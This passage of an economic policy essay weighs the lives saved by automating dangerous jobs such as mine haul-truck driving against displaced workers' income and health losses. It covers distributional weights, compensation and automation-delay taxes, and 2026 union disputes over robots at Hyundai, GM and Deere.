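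The larger losses in the table are plausible. Bartik (2015), in *The Social Value of Job Loss*, estimated the social cost of a lost job in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the men in the Pennsylvania study of displaced workers lost an average of about $200,000 in lifetime earnings.

The number of years depends on how long the job would have lasted without automation. At a mine that would have closed in five years anyway, drivers avoid only five years of danger, and the break-even rate for a $100,000 loss rises to 154. At a mine that would have run for generations, one layoff also removes the danger for the driver's successors, and the rate approaches 21.

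The rate is also 21 if the managers would have bought the trucks a few years later anyway. Buying them now brings the layoffs forward instead of adding to them, and at 3 percent, bringing a $100,000 loss forward costs $3,000 for each year. This assumes the mine would have laid off just as many drivers later, though some would have retired by then.

Automation can make a displaced worker less safe if his next job is more dangerous. The obvious work for a laid-off haul-truck driver is driving a truck on public roads, where the fatality rate is about ten points higher than in the pit. He would then lose pay and be in more danger. The effect is smaller for the country as a whole, because the freight company would otherwise have hired someone else.

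Counting injuries changes the result less than one might expect. In Gihleb and colleagues' study of American manufacturing, robots prevented 1.75 injuries a year per 100 workers in heavily exposed areas. If each is valued as a minor injury, at $43,000, the benefit is about $750 per worker a year, equivalent to preventing about five deaths per 100,000 workers.

### Letting drivers leave on their own

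Replacing drivers only as they leave has a much larger effect. If a fifth of the 100 drivers quit or retire each year, phasing in the trucks over five years avoids about 67 layoffs, worth $6.7 million at $100,000 each. The remaining drivers spend about 300 driver-years in their cabs over that period. At 16 deaths per 100,000 driver-years, that is 0.05 of an expected death, worth about $700,000. Counting only the effects on workers, the avoided layoffs are worth nearly ten times as much as the added risk of death.

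The slower schedule costs the owners $15,000 in savings for each of those 300 driver-years, or about $4.5 million. It still comes out about $1.5 million ahead for everyone together, but it would come out behind if the trucks saved more than about $20,000 a year per driver. The $6.7 million is also a high estimate, because a driver who was going to quit next year anyway would have lost much less than $100,000 in a layoff.

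### People outside the cab

The break-even rate falls quickly when the work also kills people who don't do it. Heavy-truck drivers on American roads die at a rate of about 36 a year per 100,000 jobs, so moving a driver to an average job lowers that rate by about 32, two-thirds of the 47 needed to break even. The other 15 have to come from fewer deaths among other people. Crashes involving heavy trucks kill about 136 other people a year per 100,000 driving jobs, so driverless trucks would need to reduce those deaths by about 11 percent.

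If each driver lost $200,000, the trucks would need to kill 46 percent fewer third parties. Federal investigators traced the critical error to the truck or its driver in a similar share (44 percent) of collisions between trucks and passenger vehicles.

It is hard to find out whether automated trucks achieve the 11 percent cut in fatal crashes. A developer would need about 9 billion miles of driving to confirm a 20 percent cut, and several times more to confirm an 11 percent cut. Legislators will have to use injury crashes as a proxy for fatal ones when they decide.

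A death averted among other road users should count in full. Arnold's distinction matters here because a truck driver's pay may already include some compensation for his risk of being killed, while other road users receive no such premium.

The people who build the machines also take risks. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1994) calculated the harm to workers from producing goods, including safety equipment, by tracing each purchase back through the industries that supply it. On average, the cost of worker deaths and injuries came to 3 to 4 percent of spending. For driverless equipment at $45,000 a year per driver, that would be $1,350 to $1,800 a year, about the value of the reduction in the driver's own risk of death.

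The figure is probably too high now, because work has become safer since the data were collected. If the machine makers' wages cover their risks, the price of the truck already includes that compensation, so the figure should be left out of the dollar total. A count of deaths should include it, but only to the extent that the money would otherwise have gone to safer production.

### Comparing deaths with deaths

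Analysts who distrust dollar values for lives can compare deaths directly. A plausible death rate from all causes for men in their forties is 400 per 100,000 a year. If losing a job raises that rate by 10 to 15 percent, the long-run increase Sullivan and von Wachter estimated, it would add 40 to 60 deaths a year per 100,000 displaced men, and few occupations have a workplace fatality rate that high.

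A 3 percent increase in mortality (12.7 / 400) would cancel the safety gain for haul-truck drivers who move to average jobs. The figure is about 6 percent for truck drivers in general, 8 percent for underground machine operators and 27 percent for loggers. Only the figure for loggers is well above the increase that the Pennsylvania study found.

Counting years of life instead of deaths doesn't strengthen the case for automating the trucks. Over 20 years, automating the jobs of 100 haul-truck drivers averts about 0.25 deaths, which saves roughly 10 years of life if each victim would have lived another 40 years. If each of the 100 drivers lost 1.0 to 1.5 years of life, the Pennsylvania estimate for men displaced at 40, the total loss would be 100 to 150 years.

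The Pennsylvania figures may be too high for a mine today. They come from long-serving men in a severe regional slump. Men who lost more pay also had larger increases in mortality, so a mine that moves its drivers to other jobs at similar wages should expect a smaller effect. Losing health insurance may have contributed to the deaths too, though the data couldn't show who lost it, and Americans who lose a job today have more ways to stay insured than in the early 1980s.

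Double counting creates an error in the other direction. The death records cover every cause, including accidents at work, so the 10 to 15 percent estimate already subtracts any danger the men escaped by leaving their old jobs. Setting it against the averted work deaths counts that escape twice, and the harm from job loss itself must be somewhat larger than the estimate.

### Deaths caused by lost income

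A separate line of research asks how many deaths result from any loss of income, whether or not anyone loses a job. People with less money spend less on doctors, safer cars and decent housing, and on average they die sooner. Economists call the comparison of these deaths with the deaths a policy prevents health-health analysis. It needs one number, the amount of lost income that leads to one additional death:

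deaths caused = income lost / income lost per death

Keeney (1990), in *Mortality Risks Induced by Economic Expenditures*, used the gap in death rates between richer and poorer people to build the first formal model of deaths caused by spending, and concluded that some expensive safety programs may cause more deaths than they prevent. His central estimate was one death for every $7.25 million spent, in 1980 dollars. Lutter and Morrall (1994), in *Health-Health Analysis*, estimated one death for every $9 million to $12 million. Keeney (1994), in *Mortality Risks Induced by the Costs of Regulations*, looked at costs that fall on the people in a single industry, and included stress from job loss among the causes of death.

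The method reached government in 1992, when OSHA wanted tighter limits on air contaminants at work, which it expected to prevent 8 to 13 deaths a year at a cost of $163 million. The White House budget office divided that cost by $7.5 million per death, got 22 deaths, and suspended its review of the rule. Members of Congress were furious, and two of the office's analysts had to testify. Congress's auditors then objected that a correlation between income and death rates doesn't prove that lost income causes deaths.

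Sick people earn less, so some of the correlation between income and health comes from health affecting income. Education also raises income and lengthens life, and some researchers found that most of the link between income and health disappears when they control for it. In *Death by Regulation*, Broughel and Viscusi (2017) agree with critics that the early estimates of the income loss that causes one death are too low for these reasons. They also find it odd that the estimates were close to the value of a statistical life (VSL). If a loss of $10 million caused a death, people who spent $10 million of their own money to prevent one would save no lives on net.

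Their alternative avoids the correlation. Viscusi's *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* (1994) derived the formula:

income lost per death = VSL / share of each extra dollar that people spend on health

The reasoning is that people buy health until the last life they save costs them one VSL, so cutting health spending by one VSL leads to one more death. If people cut their health spending by 10 cents for each dollar of income they lose, an income loss of ten VSLs leads to one more death. Broughel and Viscusi estimate the share at 7.6 to 12.5 cents. At the $9.4 million VSL that DOT recommended when they wrote, the income loss that leads to one death is $75 million to $123 million. Broughel and Viscusi (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, raised this to between $83 million and about $134 million. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the same shares give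 $114 million to $186 million.

Suppose the mine's 100 drivers lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in all. The methods give widely different estimates of how many will die as a result.

| Method | Deaths among the 100 drivers |
|---|---|
| Broughel and Viscusi's formula with the current VSL | 0.05–0.09 |
| Lutter and Morrall's figure, adjusted for inflation | 0.4–0.5 |
| Sullivan and von Wachter's increase in mortality, over 20 years | 0.8–1.2 |
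| *Deaths averted by removing the drivers, over 20 years* | *0.25* |

By the formula, the trucks prevent more deaths than they cause, even if every driver loses his job. The other two methods give the opposite result. The formula counts only reduced spending on health, and leaves out stress, drinking and loss of status.

A study of Swedish lottery winners that Broughel and Viscusi review found no effect of wealth on adult deaths, though it did find better mental health. An earlier Swedish study found that winners were less likely to die. If money alone has a weak effect on mortality, most of the deaths after layoffs come from losing the job itself, and methods based on income will miss them. The study of displaced workers looked at job loss directly, so its figure deserves more weight, with a large discount for the special conditions in Pennsylvania.

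Critics who doubt the method in general make an exception that fits job losses from automation. Portney and Stavins (1994), in *Regulatory Review of Environmental Policy*, found that the health effects of compliance costs are unlikely to be significant in most applications. According to Broughel and Viscusi, they meant to except large losses of income, such as those from unemployment. A rule that costs every household $5 is very different from an automation purchase that costs 100 households $100,000 each in lost income.

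A closer precedent is a proposed ban on harvesting oysters in the Gulf of Mexico. Researchers estimated that it would prevent about 17 deaths a year from food poisoning, and that the fishermen's lost income would cause 8 to 12. By these estimates, the ban would save lives overall, but the deaths from lost income would offset 47 to 71 percent of the deaths prevented.

Automation also differs from a regulation because much of the money drivers lose goes to owners and customers. If lost income kills drivers, extra income should save some lives among owners and customers, though fewer if they are richer than the drivers. One study that Broughel and Viscusi cite found that it takes about twice as large a loss to cause a death among the richest fifth of Americans as among the poorest fifth. Moving $10 million from the poorest to the richest would then cause about twice as many deaths as it prevented,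 so net deaths would rise even though total income stayed the same.

Broughel and Viscusi suggest counting these deaths, in dollars, when calculating a regulation's net benefits. Arnold's argument suggests leaving them out. A driver who skips a medical checkup to pay the rent has chosen what to give up, so his lost income already measures the harm, and adding the value of his lost health would count it twice. That seems right for harm from reduced spending. It doesn't apply to a heart attack brought on by the shock of a layoff, which the driver didn't choose and which the figure for lost pay doesn't include.

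### Factory robots at the current value of a life

Ang and colleagues estimated that robots in American factories led to 42 more work deaths and 33,209 fewer injuries a year. To combine the two effects, they valued each death at $6.2 million or $12.3 million. They valued each injury at either $32,900, which covers medical bills and the cost of replacing the worker, or $57,400, the amount workers would pay to avoid it. The avoided injuries were worth $1.1 billion or $1.9 billion a year.

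Those amounts are in 2023 dollars, and DOT's VSL for that year is $13.2 million. At that value the 42 deaths cost about $550 million, or 29 to 51 percent of the value of the averted injuries. At $14.2 million they cost about $600 million. The averted injuries are still worth more than the deaths cost, but by a factor of two to three and a half instead of up to seven. The balance may be more favorable in other countries, since Filomena and Principe found that robots reduced both deaths and injuries in Italy, so both would count as benefits there.

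The sum covers only what happened at work. O'Brien and colleagues' estimate, if it holds for the whole country, implies about 2,600 additional deaths a year among Americans aged 45 to 54 by 2007. At $13.2 million per death, that is about $34 billion. The matching yearly total for injuries is nearly 500,000 by 2010. Ang and colleagues' figure is 33,209 because they divided a change in a yearly rate by the number of years. Those nearly 500,000 injuries are worth $16 billion to $29 billion.

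When deaths outside the factory are included, the estimated health harms of American robots exceed the benefits. The analyst should not also add Ang and colleagues' work deaths, because some are probably already among the 2,600. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different years and measure robots differently. It also omits the benefit of cheaper goods and the harm of lost pay. Still, the result depends far more on whether the deaths in the wider community are real than on the VSL.

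### Cheaper ways to prevent the same deaths

So far the comparison has been between driverless trucks and doing nothing. But a manager who cares about safety has other options, so the right measure of automation's benefit is how much it improves on the best of them.

Each haul truck needs about four drivers, so at 16 deaths per 100,000 drivers a year, the yearly risk per truck is valued at about $9,100. Suppose collision alarms and better road edges would prevent a third of these deaths. They would be worth buying for less than about $3,000 a year per truck, and nobody would lose a job. Then replacing the drivers would avert further risk worth $4,200 a year, net of the risks of their next jobs. If each driver loses $100,000, the layoffs cost the four of them the equivalent of $26,900 a year. The owners may still want the driverless system because it saves them $60,000 a year per truck after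 paying for the equipment, but their reason would then be financial.

Mendeloff and Kaplan (1989), in *Are Large Differences in "Lifesaving" Costs Justified?*, noted that the cost per death prevented often varies 10-fold or even 100-fold between government programs. Broughel and Viscusi cite an estimate that some US states prevented deaths for $327,000 to $867,000 each by extending Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. These figures are a reason to fund cheaper programs first, but a weaker reason to reject a particular robot, because a mine that decides not to buy one won't give the money to Medicaid.

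### Robots that cost more than workers

Anthropic found that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of job tasks, so automating dangerous work would usually mean replacing a person with a more expensive machine. The next table shows how much more a machine could cost per job each year and still be worth buying for the deaths it averts. It assumes that displaced workers move to jobs with the average fatality rate. The third column also assumes that they lose no pay.

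| Work | Fall in deaths per 100,000 jobs | Extra cost justified, no lost pay | Extra cost justified, $100,000 loss per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 107 | $15,200 | $8,500 |
| Heavy trucks, including 44% of third-party deaths | 92 | $13,100 | $6,400 |
| Underground mining machines | 32 | $4,600 | None |
| Haul trucks in mines | 13 | $1,800 | None |

These are upper limits. If the old wage included a full risk premium, the employer already saves that premium by automating, so the worker's own safety justifies no extra spending on the machine. A logger's pay that fully reflected his risk would be $15,200 higher than it otherwise would be, and a machine that cost more than that wage would not be worth buying. Paying more for a machine makes sense when the wage doesn't reflect the danger, whether because workers don't know about it, can't bargain over it, or are not the ones who get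 killed.

The limits are also small compared with the extra cost of many robots. Automating all of a welder's work costs about five times as much as employing the welder. For a welder paid $50,000 a year, the extra cost is $200,000 a year, and averted deaths could justify it only if the job killed more than 1,400 in 100,000 workers a year. Preventing diseases from welding fumes would add to the benefit, but not on that scale.

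A mine that paid an extra $10,000 a year per driver for driverless trucks would spend about $79 million for each death averted. That is more than five times the current value of a statistical life (VSL), and it approaches the level at which Broughel and Viscusi expect safety spending to cause more deaths than it prevents.

Replacing workers with robots that are only slightly cheaper can also reduce output in the long run. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models an economy in which people learn on the job and move up to more productive work. Automating the junior tasks takes away early pay, so fewer people start careers that require years of experience, and the economy later runs short of experienced workers. The savings from the machines outweigh this shortage only if they are large.

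This theoretical result applies only where the automated job is a step toward a better one, as haul-truck driving can be. If driverless trucks barely pay for themselves, the mine's savings could be smaller than the value of the training it stops providing. In the model, the path to lower output is Pareto efficient, so no policy could make some people better off without making others worse off.

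## Who gains, who loses, and how losers can be compensated

In Asriyan and colleagues' model, automating junior work benefits people who already have experience. Their pay rises as experienced workers become scarce, and they never had to start on the lower junior wage. Later entrants bear the loss. A total for the whole economy does not show this kind of split between winners and losers, and automating a dangerous job creates several.

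### Eight groups

| Group | Possible gain | Possible loss | How certain | Does anyone know who they are? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | Less danger, if the next job is safer | Pay, health, perhaps years of life | High for pay, moderate for health | Yes |
| Workers who stay | Safer and sometimes better-paid work | A faster pace | Varies by workplace | Yes |
| People who would have taken the jobs later | Less danger | An opening at good pay | Moderate | No |
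| Third parties | Fewer deaths | New kinds of accident | Low until the machines have a long record | No |
| Owners | Lower costs | The price of the machines | High | Partly |
| Consumers | Lower prices | Little | Moderate, but tiny for each person | No |
| Mining and factory towns | A mine or plant that stays open longer | Local spending, tax revenue, house values | High | Yes |
| Workers in poorer countries | More orders from firms that grow | Export jobs | Low | No |

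Most of the safety gain at the mine goes to people who don't work there yet. If a fifth of the 100 drivers leave each year and the managers replace them, roughly 500 different people will hold the jobs over 20 years, and today's drivers will do less than a quarter of the driving. Automating the trucks now would put all of the layoffs on today's drivers, while more than three-quarters of the averted risk would have fallen on their successors. A successor who would have known the danger and taken the job for its pay loses an option he preferred, but one who would have underestimated the danger may be better off without the offer.

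Workers who keep their jobs can do well, as the miners who stayed after the 1950 coal agreement did. But Amazon workers who worked alongside robots had to pick items faster.

The owners' gain is easier to predict. At $15,000 a year for each driver replaced, the mine saves $1.5 million a year. If the owners keep it, it goes mostly to rich households, because the wealthiest tenth of Americans hold almost all of the country's company shares (Beraja and Zorzi 2024, *Inefficient Automation*). If competition forces the mine to cut its prices, consumers get the money, but spread over 10 million households it is 15 cents each, too little for anyone to campaign for.

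Job losses are concentrated locally. The economist Enrico Moretti estimated in 2010 that each additional manufacturing job in an American city supports about 1.6 more jobs in local services. If that ratio also held in reverse for a mining town, 100 layoffs could end another 160 jobs. That estimate is probably too high, since laid-off drivers still spend some money and a mine with lower costs may stay open longer.

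Evidence is mixed on whether robots in rich countries reduce employment in poorer ones. Faber found in 2020 that areas of Mexico lost jobs when American competitors of their export industries installed robots. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers found that rich countries bought more from poorer ones as they added robots, because growing firms need more parts and materials. Robots in the United States don't make work in Mexico safer, so any jobs Mexico loses to them come without averted deaths among Mexican workers.

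### Known losers, unknown survivors

People react much more strongly when they know who is harmed, and the mine's managers will know whom they laid off but not whose deaths they averted. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will send money for a little girl's lifesaving operation but will hardly react to news that a lack of hospital funding will cause a few more deaths. In 2007, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that donors gave about twice as much to a named hungry child as to a campaign that described hunger in statistics.

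In most safety debates this tendency favors saving lives, because the person in danger, such as a trapped miner, is identifiable, while the cost of the rescue is spread across taxpayers. With automation, the identifiable people are the workers who lose their jobs. The same tendency also adds to the blame when a machine kills someone, because nobody can identify the people it saved.

When firms shrink by hiring less, the people who lose out are anonymous too. Few people protest on behalf of applicants who never got an interview, which helps explain why companies prefer this method and why it can go too far without being noticed.

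### Winners who could pay

A change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement, and almost no real project qualifies. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, which a project passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Plain cost-benefit analysis applies this test, because a positive total means the gains are more than enough to cover the losses. If the mine's owners gain $15,000 a year and a driver loses $12,000, the owners could pay him $12,000 and keep $3,000, but the test does not require them to pay him anything.

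Hicks's defense was that gains and losses even out over many projects, leaving nearly everyone richer than if society had blocked every change that hurt someone. This is plausible for a country over a century, but less so for a 50-year-old driver, who doesn't have time to wait for his share. The losses also aren't random, since the workers most exposed to robots tend to be less educated and lower paid than others.

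Compensation rarely matches the loss. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in 2013 that in the American areas most exposed to Chinese imports, government benefits rose by only a small fraction of the income that people lost. The United States had a program for such workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining and income support. Congress gave it $551 million in 2022, but the program stopped certifying new groups of workers that July because its authorization had lapsed. It never covered people who lost their jobs only because of automation.

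Ulen (2020), in *Disruptive Technology, Work, and Innovation*, nevertheless treats TAA as a precedent. Ulen argues strongly against stopping innovations that disrupt jobs, and would instead transfer part of their benefits to the people they harm. TAA shows that a government can run such a scheme, but it is poor evidence that a government will keep funding one.

Full compensation is possible in theory. In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI replaces some workers and makes others more productive. Taxing the more productive workers enough to keep the replaced workers at their old wage always leaves the taxed group better off than before, because total output has grown. The necessary tax rate first rises as AI improves, then falls. To do this, a government would have to tell the two groups apart and tax them differently, which is hard when the same machine helps one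 driver and replaces another.

### Weighting dollars by income

An analyst who objects to counting every dollar equally can apply distributional weights, which make a dollar count for more when it goes to, or comes from, a poorer person. The reasoning is that losing $1,000 hurts more on an income of $50,000 than on $200,000. The usual formula is

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

where η measures how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises. American budget officials recommended 1.4 in 2023, in guidance that the Trump administration withdrew in 2025. British guidance uses 1.3. At 1.4, a dollar lost by someone on $50,000 counts 4^1.4, or about seven, times as much as a dollar gained by someone on $200,000.

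Suppose the mine's owners have incomes of $200,000, and a laid-off driver who loses $12,000 a year lives on about $50,000. The table gives the yearly result in the owners' dollars.

| Exponent η | Weight on the driver's loss | Owners' gain minus weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 1 | +$3,000 |
| 1 | 4 | −$33,000 |
| 1.4 | 7 | −$69,000 |
| 2 | 16 | −$177,000 |

Any exponent above about 0.16 turns the gain into a loss, so the dispute over whether 1.4 is too high hardly matters here. Who receives the savings matters much more. If they go to customers who also live on $50,000, both sides have the same weight, so the plain total of $3,000 is right, apart from a common multiplier.

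Many economists reject distributional weights because they can justify a lot of waste. If a poor person's dollar counts seven times as much as a rich person's, a policy that takes $6 from a rich person to deliver $1 to a poor one counts as an improvement, although a tax and payment would do it far more cheaply. These economists would choose projects by the unweighted total and leave redistribution to the tax system. That is a good argument where the redistribution happens, but where it does not, the unweighted total treats a dollar the driver loses as equal to a dollar a rich investor gains.

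### A hidden weight in the value of a life

Government agencies already apply a distributional weight when they use the same VSL for everybody, though they rarely describe it that way. If what people would pay for safety rises in proportion to income, someone on $200,000 would pay four times as much as someone on $50,000 for the same cut in risk. Using a single VSL therefore gives each dollar the poorer person would pay four times the weight of each dollar the richer person would pay.

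The single VSL is popular because few people want regulators to protect the rich more than the poor. But an analyst who uses it and then adds up lost wages without weights is inconsistent, because the driver's dollars count for more when they pay for safety than when he loses them in wages.

Using an average value for safety while counting lost earnings in unadjusted dollars favors automation wherever the displaced workers earn less than average. If DOT's $14.2 million is right for someone earning $65,000, a driver earning $50,000 would value his safety at about $10.9 million per expected death, and moving from the mine to a job of average risk would be worth $1,400 a year to him, not $1,800. A consistent analysis either compares $1,400 with his $12,000 loss, or multiplies the loss by 1.3, the ratio of the two incomes, and compares $1,800 with $15,600.

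Applying the exponent of 1.4 to deaths as well oddly values the poorer person's life at about 1.7 times the richer person's, because he would pay a quarter as much for safety but each of those dollars counts seven times as much. An exponent of 1 would value the two lives equally, and the same exponent should then apply to wages.

### What compensation has achieved

The mine could afford to compensate its drivers. Covering a loss of $100,000 each would cost about $6,700 a year per driver over 20 years, less than half of what the owners save. Even covering a loss of $200,000 each, at about $13,400 a year, would leave the owners slightly ahead.

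Severance pay is the most direct way to compensate workers who lose their jobs, and Beraja and Zorzi suggest that governments could require it, or charge higher payroll taxes, after layoffs caused by automation. In a 2007 study of Austria, Card, Chetty and Weber compared workers who had just qualified for two months' severance with workers who had just missed it. Those who got severance were 8 to 12 percent slower to find work, and their new jobs were no better. The money evidently let people who were short of cash search for longer, but it did not restore their earnings. A requirement that covers only automation could also lead to disputes about whether a machine or a fall in sales caused the layoff.

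Wage insurance pays part of the gap between a worker's old wage and a lower new one. TAA offered it to people aged 50 and over, covering half the gap, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those eligible were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years, and earned over $18,000 more in the first four years. They calculated that the program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. This is unusually good evidence for a labor market program, although it comes from workers hurt by trade rather than automation. The payment is small beside a $100,000 loss, and it does nothing for people who never find another job.

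The results for retraining vary more. Hyman compared workers whose applications went, largely by chance, to TAA investigators with higher or lower approval rates, and found that those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The yearly advantage faded to zero by the end of that period. A large randomized evaluation of the main federal training program, published in 2017, found little sign that access to funded training raised earnings within 30 months. Retraining probably helps some displaced workers a good deal, but it can't be relied on to restore a driver's old wage.

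Automating drivers' jobs only as they leave would prevent most of the layoffs at the mine, so there would be fewer workers to compensate. But automation could then go only as fast as drivers leave, and the people who would have filled those jobs get no compensation from any of these schemes.

### Slowing automation down

Beraja and Zorzi make the most developed case for delaying automation, based on what happens when displaced workers cannot borrow. Their argument does not depend on caring more about poor people.

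A laid-off driver may earn very little for two years while he looks for work or retrains, then recover part of his old income. If he could borrow against his later earnings, he could spread the loss over the rest of his life. Most people in his position can't, so they have to cut their spending sharply in those two years, when a dollar is worth far more to them than it will be ten years later. The firm that buys the self-driving trucks ignores this when it weighs today's costs against future savings at the ordinary interest rate, so it automates sooner than it would if it considered how badly he needs money now. A short delay would cost the firm's owners some savings, but it would give him income when he needs it most.

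To estimate the size of the effect, Beraja and Zorzi built a simulation that matches American wages and job changes since 1980. Just over half of the workers start in occupations that firms can automate. Those who switch occupation permanently lose 18 percent of their productivity, and nobody can borrow. Without intervention, the economy completes half of its automation in 16 years. The best policy extends this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5 percent, peaks at 6.5 to 7 percent after a decade and disappears by about year 25.

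The total gain is modest, equivalent to 0.20 percent more consumption. Workers in the automated occupations gain 0.80 percent, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. *Slowing down automation may have economic benefits* (Olson 2022) reported a much larger gain of 4 percent and advice to halve the speed of automation. Both figures come from Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 draft, and the published version replaced them.

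Cash could do the same for the displaced workers. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that about $19,000 for each of them would match the benefit of the slowdown, at a cost of $1.1 trillion for the whole workforce. That is about 40 times the value of funding TAA at its 2022 level forever. They take this expense as a reason to prefer delay. But the $1.1 trillion is a transfer, so most of it is not a cost to the country as a whole, and it is large partly because it covers some 58 million people.

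The model does not include deaths, so any lives the delayed machines would have saved have to be counted separately. If automation proceeds at the speed the model assumes, lengthening the half-life from 16 to 22 years delays the average job's automation by 6 / ln 2, or about 8.7 years. At 92 averted deaths a year for every 100,000 heavy-truck jobs, that delay would mean about 800 more deaths per 100,000 jobs.

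At a 2 percent discount rate, roughly the interest rate in the model, the safety lost over those years is worth 3.6 times one year's safety gain. The table compares this loss with the $19,000 that the delay is worth to each displaced worker.

| Work | Yearly value of averted deaths per job | Cost of the delay in deaths, per job |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | $15,200 | $55,000 |
| Heavy trucks, including 44% of third-party deaths | $13,100 | $47,000 |
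| Underground mining machines | $4,600 | $17,000 |
| Haul trucks in mines | $1,800 | $6,500 |

Delaying automation does more harm through workplace deaths than it does good for the worker if the machine would avert more than about 37 deaths a year per 100,000 jobs. Most jobs in the simulation are far less dangerous than that. A tax on automation would therefore cause few deaths in most jobs, but extending it to logging or trucking could do more harm than good if the machines are as safe as their makers hope. Exempting the most dangerous work would avoid much of this conflict. The table leaves out deaths that slower layoffs might prevent among displaced workers, which would favor delay, and losses to other workers, which would count against it.

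### Queues for retraining

Speed matters even if everyone can borrow. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models a retraining system with a limited number of places. In simplified form, the number of people who finish retraining each year is

Z × (1 − e^(−U/Z))

where U is the number of people in the queue and Z is the most the system can handle in a year. Suppose a region can handle 100 a year, and a person in an empty system needs a year on average. With 20 displaced workers in the queue, about 18 finish per year. With 200, about 86 finish, so each person's chance is less than half as good. Some of those who wait give up and move to disability benefits or early retirement.

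Levy Yeyati compares two paths that displace the same number of workers. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. The share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labor force rises from 8 percent on the slow path to 26 percent on the fast one. To make up for that, the technology would have to raise labor productivity by at least 7.2 percent, or by 12 percent if time outside work is assumed to have no value. At the peak, each additional layoff also costs other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, and firms do not take this loss into account.

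The 26 percent figure comes from simulations rather than observed data, but the mechanism is easy to imagine in a town where 100 drivers apply to the same college in the same month. Expanding the college is an alternative to slowing the mine's automation, and unlike a delay, it doesn't keep drivers in truck cabs longer.

A tax that slows automation also raises money that can compensate displaced workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) studies firms whose workers are also one another's customers. With ten equal firms, each bears only a tenth of the sales lost when the workers it lays off spend less, so all of them automate too much. A tax equal to the other nine-tenths corrects this. Returning the revenue to the firms would restore their profits but would not compensate displaced workers, so the paper favors giving it to the workers, first as income and later as retraining.

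### Hyundai's robots

Unions tried to settle some of these matters by bargaining in 2026, most openly at the South Korean carmaker Hyundai. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and plans to use Atlas at its Georgia plant from 2028 and then elsewhere. In June, more than 86 percent of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to authorize a strike, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026). The union wanted guaranteed employment and working conditions when AI and robots arrived, and a bonus worth 30 percent of the company's profit. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reported that it also sought a veto over the robots. In July, Hyundai replied that the strike was about pay and conditions, not robots, according to *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (Darth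 Sahara, 2026).

Hyundai Motor lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won (roughly $1.7 billion) in sales to the strikes, which included the first full-day walkout in ten years. On August 31 union members approved a settlement with 61.55 percent in favor, according to Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). The settlement raised pay and committed the company to hiring 500 production workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. Management agreed to share information on new projects. Both sides accepted that robotics is essential to the company's survival, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

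The terms reported in the press include neither a veto nor a guarantee of employment. 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, cite an interpretation of the deal as a trade between the speed of the factory's transformation and job security. That security is limited, because Hyundai could shrink its workforce a good deal without laying anyone off. If the union's 39,638 members were spread evenly over 35-year careers, about 1,100 would retire each year, so 500 hires would replace fewer than a quarter of the workers retiring over two years. The company also agreed to raise the retirement age from 60 to 65 if the law changes, which would protect current workers for longer but leave fewer openings for young ones.

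Korean accident law gives firms another reason to automate. Under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since 2022, an executive whose neglect of safety duties leads to a worker's death can go to prison for at least a year, and the company can be fined up to 5 billion won, about $3.6 million. The maximum fine is well below the American value of a statistical life, but insurance can't cover a prison sentence. Having a robot do the most dangerous task removes that risk for the executive.

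The law's effect on robot sales is hard to measure because South Korea already had more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country. Robots don't remove every danger. In 2024 three researchers suffocated in a vehicle test chamber at Hyundai's Ulsan plant, and a humanoid on the assembly line would not have prevented their deaths. Korean law also makes layoffs difficult by requiring employers to show an urgent business need. Managers who could be imprisoned over a death and sued over a layoff therefore have good reason to buy machines and cut jobs as workers retire.

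### The American auto union

The United Auto Workers (UAW) has no comparable settlement on robots yet. Its president, Shawn Fain, called AI and humanoid robots a "profound threat" in June, according to *We Are In A Fight For Humanity* (2026). The union wants workers to share the gains from higher productivity, and it wants guarantees that new technology won't simply mean fewer jobs, according to Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs*. Carmakers answer that they need the machines to compete with Chinese rivals, and that a plant that can't compete will lose all its jobs.

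General Motors installed about 50 robot arms to help attach parts at its Factory Zero plant in Detroit while 1,300 workers were still out of work after a layoff that was supposed to be temporary, according to Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026). The union has filed grievances. GM says the robots improve safety and efficiency and still need people to work with them.

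The robots didn't cause the layoffs, despite the suspicious timing. GM cut those jobs after scaling back its plans for electric vehicles, and fifty robot arms could hardly replace 1,300 people on their own. The robots may, however, reduce the number of people GM calls back. GM's safety claim is plausible for lifting and reaching, given that robots mostly reduced milder injuries in American factories, but it has little bearing on deaths, which are rare on an assembly line.

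Members of the same union at the tractor maker Deere rejected a two-year contract extension in August, with job security as a main complaint. The offer included raises of 4 percent a year, according to Bomey (2026), in *UAW and Deere are set to clash amid AI sales boom*. Workers who turn down a raise because they fear for their jobs put a high value on security, though the vote doesn't measure how high. The UAW (2026) said 1,600 Deere workers were still laid off and blamed outsourcing, not robots.

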